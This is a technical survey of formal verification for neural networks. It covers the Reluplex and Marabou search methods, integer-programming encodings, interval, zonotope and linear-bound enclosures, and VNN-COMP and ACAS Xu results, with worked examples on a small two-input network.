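# Formal verification of neural networks in isolation: methods, competition results and the gap to system safety

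## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

Formal verification of a neural network means using software, called a verifier, to prove that the trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. The verifier proves the claim, finds an input that gives an unacceptable output, or stops without an answer.

The usual way to check a neural network is to run it on many inputs and look at the results. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the input space is effectively infinite, so no set of tests can cover it. The untested inputs matter most where networks control machinery. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tried its verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's 45 small networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and any intruder,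 and recommend a turn or no turn. Tool developers have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, and benchmarks that range from image classifiers to power grids.

A verifier checks whether the function a network computes meets a given condition on its outputs for every input in a given set, which does not establish whether the network is "safe".

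### The network as a formula

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers and never loops back. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases; together these two steps make an affine map. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every number that results. The activation function that dominates verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In the notation of Katz and colleagues, layer i computes

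Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

from the values of the layer before it. Many networks leave the ReLU off the last layer, so that outputs can be negative. Training fixes the weights and biases, and for the verifier they are constants.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each in [−1, 1].

Each of the two ReLUs either passes its input through or outputs zero, which gives four cases. The diagonals of the input square separate these cases, and the formula for y is linear within each quarter.

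| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Part of the square | y | Range of y there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | right: −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| passes | blocks | upper: −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| blocks | passes | lower: x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| blocks | blocks | left: x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0 | 0 |

So the true range of y is [0, 2]. The output reaches 2 along the whole right edge of the square, where the two terms are 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂. The property to prove, that y stays below 2.5, therefore holds with a margin of 0.5. Four cases are easy to check by hand, but the number of cases can double with every added ReLU, and each ACAS Xu network has 300.

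### What counts as a property

A property specifies a set X of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in X. Liu and colleagues write this as an implication: if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y, where f is the network and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in X whose output is not in Y.

Many tools look for a counterexample to the property, and report "sat" if one exists and "unsat" if none does. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that this convention comes from logic solvers. In the competition tables, "unsat" therefore means that the property holds. A competition task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, because four of its ten properties apply to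 all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each.

The property that turns up most often in benchmarks is local robustness: a classifier's answer must stay the same for all inputs within a distance ε of one given input x₀. In symbols,

X = { x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }, and fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every class j ≠ k.

Here fⱼ(x) is the network's score for class j, and k is the class that should score highest. The ∞-norm measures the largest change in any one coordinate, so X is a box around x₀. One 2026 benchmark uses images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and sets ε to 1/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even if only whole steps count, the box can hold 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

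The box is still a tiny part of the input space. A robustness proof for one photograph does not show that the network is robust around another. If k is the label that the network gave x₀, a network that assigns the same wrong label to the whole box also satisfies the property. Benchmarks that set k to the true label avoid this problem.

Other properties put limits on the output over a region that somebody chose for its meaning:

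l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in X.

The claim that y stays below 2.5 is of this kind. So are the "if-then" properties that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. These properties compare outputs with fixed numbers, whereas the ACAS Xu properties compare outputs with each other. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

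A verifier needs no special method for conditions that are linear in the output, because they can be built into the network's last layer, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains. For example, the small network can compute 2.5 − y instead of y, and the verifier then checks whether that single output is positive over the whole square.

Monotonicity is a less obvious fit. It requires that raising one input never lowers the output:

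f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ lie in X and differ only in coordinate i, with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulation in credit scoring and insurance pricing requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. This condition compares two runs of the network, but the scheme with X and Y describes only one. A verifier can handle it by treating two copies of the network as a single larger network, feeding x to one copy and x′ to the other, and checking that the output f(x′) − f(x) is never negative. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks this check falls in the same complexity class as checking an output interval. Part of the obstacle was the competition's file format, which could not express a property that applies one network twice until version 2.0, introduced in 2026.

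*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) checks the sign of the network's gradient over the entire input domain, so it treats monotonicity as a global property, unlike robustness, which is local. Monotonicity can also be checked locally, as in the Collins benchmark, which tests it only for shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point.

The small network is monotone in x₁ because both of its terms rise with x₁. It is not monotone in x₂, and a counterexample is the pair of inputs (0, −1) and (0, 0), where raising x₂ from −1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0.

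### Three verdicts

A verifier can return "proved", "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown". It is sound if every property it reports as "proved" holds. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, and incomplete if it may return "unknown" however long it runs.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines soundness as missing no violations and completeness as raising no false alarms. Liu and colleagues let an incomplete method return "violated" when its rough estimate of the outputs extends outside Y, even though the true outputs may all lie inside. It is clearer to return "unknown" in that situation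 and reserve "violated" for cases where the method has found an input that violates the property.

A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, so the usefulness of a sound tool depends on how often it gives a definite answer. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026 as a deliberately plain baseline, is a minimal example. It searches for a counterexample, then computes sound but often loose bounds on the network's outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the question.

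Completeness does not limit how long a verifier can take. Kaulen also ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 2,994 of them, and for a user with a deadline, a timeout is no more useful than an answer of "unknown".

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, as the competition organisers do, but a "proved" verdict usually comes with no evidence that others can check. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, since only that tool can supply a counterexample. If no tool finds the counterexample, a false "proved" may go unnoticed.

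### What testing and attacks can show

Testing can refute a property, but it can prove one only if the set of inputs is small enough to test exhaustively. An adversarial attack is a form of testing that starts at a point in X, uses the network's gradient to move towards inputs where the condition is closest to failing, and repeats this from other starting points. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) calls such a search a falsifier, as opposed to a verifier. A falsifier that finds a counterexample refutes the property, but Brix and colleagues state explicitly that a failed search does not settle whether the property holds.

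Some counterexamples are easy to find by random testing. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) takes the function f(x) = x, allows inputs within 0.1 of 1, and requires an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 violates this condition, as does about half of the allowed interval, so a handful of random points would include a counterexample.

Now draw a thousand random points from the input square of the small network. About 26 of them will give an output above 1.9. The largest output will typically lie within 0.01 of 2, and none will exceed 2. This looks like excellent support for the claim that y stays below 2.5. But consider a second network, with one more hidden neuron:

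y′ = y + 100 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99).

At the corner (1, 1) its output is 3, so the property is false. The extra term is zero everywhere except in a small region at that corner, covering 1/80,000 of the square. A test of 1,000 random points misses this region almost 99% of the time, and the two networks then give the same output at every tested point. Those results cannot prove the property, because it holds for only one of the networks.

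A gradient attack does much better here. If it starts in the upper quarter of the square, it climbs into the corner and finds the violation. If it starts in the right or lower quarter, it nearly always climbs to 2 and stops. In the left quarter the gradient is zero, so it never moves. About one start in four succeeds, and a few dozen random starts would almost certainly be enough.

Even a strong attack can miss a counterexample, so a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 26 small networks, each trained to misclassify ten chosen points and otherwise resist attack. Zhou and colleagues searched for counterexamples near those points with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, at 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which bundles several attack methods. The attacks succeeded in 54 of the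 260 cases and found nothing in the other 206, although every case contained a counterexample by construction. In the two networks where they measured distances, the chosen points lay, on average, less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classifies correctly, inside boxes that extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

The experiment shows that a property can be false even when a very extensive attack finds no counterexample. The networks are artificial, with at most 75 inputs, and their makers worked hard to hide the errors, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary training hides a counterexample this well.

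SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, relies on sampling. It spreads sample points over the input set, refines the highest and lowest outputs by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the observed output range excludes a violation. Its own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On the competition's main track, SobolBox scored 204 such verdicts, and the organisers counted two results from the tool as wrong or lacking a counterexample. This is decent evidence that such verdicts are mostly right, but a wrong one is detected only if another tool finds the counterexample.

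### How far a proof reaches

A "proved" verdict applies only to the network, input set and condition that were checked, under an assumed arithmetic. The proof that y stays below 2.5 covers only the square. Just outside it, at x₁ = 1.3 and x₂ = 0, the output is 2.6. The proof also doesn't establish whether 1.7 is the right output at a given point, because the condition only requires y to be below 2.5.

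A proof also depends on the network's exact weights. Retraining the network, even slightly, produces a different function that needs its own proof. A guarantee over a range of weights, for example to allow for memory faults, is a different kind of problem. Wurm shows that unknown weights then multiply unknown neuron values, so the linear arithmetic behind ordinary verification no longer suffices. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks in floating point, which rounds.

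Verifiers produce such proofs by exact search through the on-off cases of the ReLUs, by over-approximation, which replaces the true outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute, or by combining the two. Verisig, a tool that Ivanov and colleagues published in 2019, verifies the closed loop that a network forms with the physical system it controls, rather than the network in isolation.

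## Exact search with linear arithmetic: Reluplex, Marabou and integer programming

Once the on-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is an affine map. A verifier could therefore check each combination of states separately with the simplex method, the standard algorithm for deciding whether linear equations and inequalities have a solution. An ACAS Xu network can have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and exact verifiers differ mainly in how many they can skip. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved, so it belongs to a large group of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast.

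### How Reluplex searches

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to put off the choice between on and off for as long as possible. It gives every ReLU two variables, z for the value that enters and v for the value that leaves. At first it ignores the link v = max(0, z) and keeps only the linear constraints. For the small network with two inputs these are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = v₁ + v₂,

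with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. To prove that y stays below 2.5, the verifier adds the opposite, y ≥ 2.5, and looks for a solution. The input square keeps z₁ and z₂ within [−2, 2], and hence v₁ and v₂ within [0, 2]. Any values that satisfy all of this and both links are a counterexample.

Simplex keeps a value for every variable. It can freely adjust some of them, and it calculates the others, called basic variables, from the equations. An update changes an adjustable variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot rearranges an equation to swap a basic variable with an adjustable one. If a basic variable is outside its limits and no adjustable variable in its equation can move in the direction that would bring it back, the linear problem has no solution.

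Reluplex adds a way to repair the links. When v differs from max(0, z), the pair is broken, and Reluplex either sets z to v or sets v to max(0, z), pivoting first if it has to. A repair may push other variables outside their limits, so simplex brings them back before the next repair. One possible run on the small network starts like this:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | v₁ | z₂ | v₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
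| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplex raises y to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Repair z₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Repair z₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Repair v₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

From the third row on, one pair is intact and the other is off by 0.5, and each repair moves the gap to the other pair. More repairs of this kind cannot help, because z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2, while v₁ + v₂ must reach 2.5.

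Repairs alone may find a solution when one exists. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network whose output always equals its input, and ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex reaches the input 0.5 after three pivots, without deciding in advance whether any ReLU is on or off.

If repairs to a pair keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem in two. The inactive case requires z ≤ 0 and v = 0, and the active case requires z ≥ 0 and v = z. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split a pair after five repairs or pivots, a threshold they found by trial.

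On the small network, suppose Reluplex first splits the ReLU that receives x₁ + x₂. If that ReLU is inactive, v₁ is 0 and y equals v₂, which is at most 2, so this case is closed. The active case stays open because, at the corner (1, 1), the values v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 0.5 satisfy every linear constraint and give y = 2.5. Reluplex then splits the other ReLU. If it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. If it is active, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2. Since y stays below 2.5 in every case, the property holds. The search closed three cases instead of the four in the full table because it didn't need to split the second ReLU when the first was inactive.

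### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

Reluplex can often reduce splitting by using its equations to tighten the bounds on each variable. Rearranging y = v₁ + v₂ gives v₁ = y − v₂, and since y is at least 2.5 and v₂ is at most 2, v₁ must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, and the same argument shows that the other ReLU is active too. Then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the small network needs no split.

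Katz and colleagues report that on real networks, after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often settled all the others. Because tightening takes time, they tightened one variable after every pivot and went through all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

Tightening also exposes conflicts, where a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit. If the first five of eight nested splits are enough to cause the conflict, Reluplex can discard the last three at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

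### Why the procedure is sound and complete

Suppose a counterexample exists. A pivot only rewrites the equations, so the counterexample still satisfies them. Tightening removes only values that no solution can take. At a split, z is either at most 0 or at least 0, so the counterexample remains in at least one of the two cases. Some branch therefore stays open, and Reluplex cannot report that the property holds. Conversely, Reluplex reports a violation only when the current values satisfy all the equations, limits and links, so the input is a genuine counterexample.

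A proof that Reluplex is complete must show that its search ends. There are only finitely many ReLUs to split, and once all of them are split, each branch is an ordinary linear problem. Simplex is guaranteed to finish on these problems if it chooses pivots by a suitable rule, such as Bland's. The cap on repairs prevents Reluplex from passing a gap back and forth forever, as it might have done in the table above.

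These proofs assume exact arithmetic. The implementation used floating point for speed and checked the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues concede that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

The developers of ACAS Xu had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace it take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.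 The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks.

| Property | What must hold | Networks | Result | Time for decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is not the worst advice | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 23 h |
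| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear" is not the best advice | 42 | holds | 7.8 h |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: "clear" is not the best advice | 42 | holds | 3.5 h |
| 5 | Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
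| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 h |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | holds | 28 h |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 5.5 h |

Reluplex answered 130 of the 171 questions with a proof and 36 with a counterexample, in about ten days of total computing time. The other five timed out. Property 6 took 548,496 splits on one small network. The average depth of nested splits never exceeded 69 for any property, out of 300 ReLUs, so the search still pruned most of the possible cases.

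The violation of property 8 revealed a real error in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be a problem with the property. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away, which was later judged acceptable. A counterexample shows only that the network and the property are inconsistent, so in both cases someone had to determine which was wrong.

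The proofs also cover less than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. They are less than a second from passing the same point on the map, and a turn of three degrees per second can change their paths very little in that time. A turn in either direction satisfies the property. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other.

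The Reluplex paper also reports tests of local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network, with five box sizes. Running time rose steeply with box size. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds when the box extended 0.01 from the input, but needed 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when it extended 0.1. Checking robustness over the whole input domain requires two copies of the network and was feasible only for small networks.

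Earlier dedicated tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons, so handling 300 was a big step. To compare Reluplex with general-purpose software, Katz and colleagues tested each program on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, of the form "can this output reach c?", with a limit of four hours per question. Of the four SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

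The answer to all eight questions was "yes", so this comparison tested how well the programs find an input, not how well they prove that none exists. The way Katz and colleagues set up the problem for Gurobi probably also put it at a disadvantage.

### A ReLU as four inequalities

Gurobi can handle a ReLU through mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that may take only whole values. Suppose the verifier already knows that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. It then adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and writes v = max(0, z) as

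v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The encoding is exact for both values of a. If a = 0, the inequality v ≤ u·a makes v equal 0, v ≥ z keeps z at or below 0, and the last inequality has no effect because z − l is never negative. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes v ≤ z, so v equals z, and v ≤ u holds anyway.

The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the whole problem linear. If this looser problem has no solution, no counterexample exists. Otherwise the solver picks one a, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves each branch the same way. How soon it can close a branch depends on l and u. On the small network, the looser problem allows y to reach 3 when both ReLUs have limits of −2 and 2, and 101 when the limits are −100 and 100, which are equally valid. Setting a = 0 for the ReLU that receives x₁ + x₂ caps y at 2 under the tight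 limits, which closes the branch. Under the loose limits y can still reach 51, so a solver that uses them unchanged has to split that branch too and ends up checking all four cases.

Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a single "very large" constant in place of u and −l. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much this kind of choice matters. Their verifier checked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could alter a classifier's answer on images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It took 3.5 seconds per image on average with separate values for l and u, and 4,598 seconds when they replaced both with the larger of the two in absolute value. Most of the increase came from computing limits for the later layers, which depend on how the earlier ones are encoded, but the final search also slowed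 from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

Tight limits take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues computed them in stages. Their verifier starts with interval arithmetic, which only adds up the lowest and highest possible contributions to each neuron. If this shows that z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear on the input set and needs no variable a. The verifier solves linear programs to narrow the range only if the sign is still undetermined. The solver then finished without branching for more than half of the images in the test case.

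This is why verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on network size. Unstable neurons are ReLUs whose inputs could be either positive or negative within the computed bounds. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST classifiers that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. The one trained to keep a computed bound on its worst-case error low averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the one trained on adversarial examples averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds.

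The largest network verified in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the network was trained with verification in mind and misclassified 73% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The result shows that exact search can handle a very large network if nearly all of its ReLUs are stable, though this network is too inaccurate for most practical uses.

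Tjeng and colleagues also reported that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that makes an MNIST classifier err. They took the Reluplex times from another publication instead of running it themselves, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Exact verification also measures how many vulnerable inputs attacks miss. For an MNIST classifier and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, projected gradient descent found errors on 39.2% of the test images. The true figure was 49.0%, so the attack missed one in five vulnerable images.

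### From Reluplex to Marabou

In 2019, the Reluplex group replaced its prototype with a new program, Marabou. It kept the cycle of repairs and splits but had its own simplex engine instead of relying on an external one. Marabou also accepted other activation functions made of linear pieces, such as the maximum of several values. It could tighten limits by following them through the layers of the network, as well as one equation at a time as Reluplex had done. If a question took too long, Marabou could divide the input region into smaller parts and check them in parallel.

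*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that by default uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of the Reluplex repairs. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from satisfying their links and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the small network, repairing one pair always looked like progress, although it broke the other. The total shows that the repairs can't succeed, because it is the gap between the demanded output of at least 2.5 and the true output of at most 2, and so can never fall below 0.5. DeepSoI searches partly at random, and a failed search doesn't by itself prove that no solution exists, so Marabou still has to split. It splits on the ReLU that appears to have the most influence on the total.

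Other changes made each step faster. Marabou now prepares its equations in advance, so a split changes only the limits on variables and never adds an equation. The developers found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. Marabou also recomputes limits through the whole network after every split. Users who have Gurobi can give it the entire problem as an integer program. Wu and colleagues justify this option by noting that Gurobi and their own search tend to do well on different problems. Marabou 2.0 can also produce a certificate for a "proved" verdict, and did so for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu instances.

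Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 instances from four of Marabou's own applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 MB. Against other tools, Marabou came second overall at VNN-COMP 2023 and first among those that ran without a graphics processor.

Marabou lets users add almost any linear constraint, including constraints on hidden neurons or between several networks. One group used this feature to check that users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters, cannot get a job done earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in some others.

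Marabou did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues do not list it among the 2026 entrants. But exact encodings are still in use. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, encodes smaller networks as mixed-integer programs after computing tight bounds for every neuron with its own faster method.

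## Fast but incomplete proofs: intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

A verifier can also skip the search through on-off cases and instead compute a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on X. If this set lies entirely inside Y, the set of acceptable outputs, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the verifier returns "unknown", because the true outputs may still all lie inside Y.

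An enclosure covers all of a network's possible behaviours, along with some impossible ones, so unlike random testing it cannot miss a violation. For example, the network y′ from the first section breaks the rule y′ < 2.5 only in a tiny corner of the input square. Interval arithmetic, the crudest enclosure, puts y′ between 0 and 5, so it cannot falsely prove the rule. But it also puts the original output y between 0 and 4, so it fails to prove that y stays below 2.5, even though this is true.

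The methods differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU, whose input z has computed limits l < 0 < u. The graph of v = max(0, z) bends at zero, and each method covers it with a simpler region. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph has slope λ = u/(u − l). On the small network, z₁ and z₂ both have limits −2 and 2, so λ = 1/2.

| Enclosure | Rule for an unstable ReLU | Range of y (true range [0, 2]) |
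|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ v ≤ u | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | λz ≤ v ≤ λ(z − l) | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds | αz ≤ v ≤ λ(z − l), for one α between 0 and 1 | [−2, 3] if α = 1, [0, 3] if α = 0 |
| Triangle | v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ λ(z − l) | [0, 3] |

None of the four proves the property.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If the inputs to a layer with weight matrix W and bias b lie between l and u, its affine outputs lie within |W|(u − l)/2 of the centre W(l + u)/2 + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both limits gives the limits on its output. This takes two matrix products per layer, about as much work as running the network twice.

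For y to reach 4, both hidden neurons would have to output 2. The first does so only at the corner (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Interval bounds don't capture this conflict because they treat the two neurons as independent. They lose precision even without a ReLU. The sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but adding the two intervals gives [−4, 4].

### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its noise term, so the analysis loses no precision in affine layers. In the small network, x₁ and x₂ can themselves serve as the noise terms.

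At an unstable ReLU, the method covers the graph with a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. A new noise term records the position within the strip. Here the strip has height 1, so

v₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2, v₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₂/2,

and therefore

y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2.

The input x₂ cancels, which lowers the upper limit from 4 to 3. The lower limit gets worse, from 0 to −1, because the strip extends below zero when z is negative. Neither range contains the other, and a verifier that computes both can keep the overlap, [0, 3].

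*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces how this rule developed. The verifier AI² used zonotopes with a needlessly loose region for the ReLU, and its successor DeepZ did much better with the parallel strip. Verifiers still regularly use zonotopes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the tool CORA pushes batches of them through a network on a graphics processor, and that PyRAT relies on several variants.

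### Lines carried back from the output

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Baader, Müller and colleagues point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that the two methods are mathematically identical. Both work backwards from the output, expressing it in terms of the last hidden layer. They then replace each ReLU with a line, substitute the affine map that feeds it, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

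Which line to use depends on a sign. For an upper limit on the output, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. For a lower limit it is the other way round. In the small network both coefficients are 1, so

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The last step has a simple general formula. Over a box that extends ε around x₀, the largest value of a linear function Ax + b is Ax₀ + b + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, x₀ is the origin, ε is 1 and A is (1, 0), which gives 3. Keeping the lines until the end lets x₂ cancel. A method that replaced each line with its largest value before adding would get 2 + 2 = 4, the same as intervals.

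The lines depend on limits l and u for every hidden neuron. CROWN finds these limits by treating each hidden neuron as the output and running the same procedure from there, so a neuron in the tenth layer needs a pass back through all the layers before it. A deep network therefore needs many passes, but each one consists of matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly and in parallel.

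This approach also works on networks that Reluplex could not handle. Reluplex splits neurons into on and off states, which requires an activation function made of linear pieces. A linear bound needs only one line above the curve and one below it, so it can also be used for smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. *Fast and Complete* notes that the same propagation works on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The resulting bounds may still be too loose to be useful.

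### Choosing the slopes

The lower line αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. To keep the area between the two lines small, CROWN and DeepPoly typically fix each α at 1 when u is larger than −l and at 0 when u is smaller.

In the small network u and −l are equal, so this rule gives no guidance, and the choice matters a great deal. With the same slope for both neurons,

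y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

The slope α = 1 gives a lower limit of −2, and α = 0 gives the exact value, 0.

α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* introduced, finds good slopes by gradient steps, the technique that also trains a network's weights. The bound −2α has gradient −2, so with a step size of 0.1 each step lowers α by 0.2. Starting from α = 1, the lower limit goes from −2 to −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and, after five steps, 0. Since every slope on the way gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop whenever the bound is good enough or time runs out.

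The best slope need not be 0 or 1. Suppose the property is that y is never less than x₁, which is true everywhere on the square. With equal slopes,

y − x₁ ≥ (2α − 1)x₁ ≥ −|2α − 1|.

This gives a bound of −1 at α = 0, at α = 1, and when one neuron has slope 0 and the other has slope 1. At α = 1/2 the bound is 0, which proves the property. A tool restricted to slopes of 0 and 1 would return "unknown".

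However, α-CROWN does no better than CROWN at proving that y stays below 2.5, because the upper limit on y uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

### The triangle as a linear program

The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, and the upper one. These three lines enclose the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph (a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points). A linear programming solver then finds the highest and lowest outputs that satisfy all the neurons' constraints together.

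Allowing the variable a in the previous section's integer program to take fractional values also gives the triangle, because eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves exactly the same three lines. This is why Gurobi's looser problem also allowed y to reach 3. The solver reaches this value at the input (1, 0), where both neurons output 1 but the triangles allow each to output 1.5.

*Fast and Complete* explains, drawing on work by Salman and colleagues, that α-CROWN with the best choice of slopes gives exactly the same bound as this linear program if both use the same limits l and u. Gradient steps on a graphics processor can therefore replace a slower solver.

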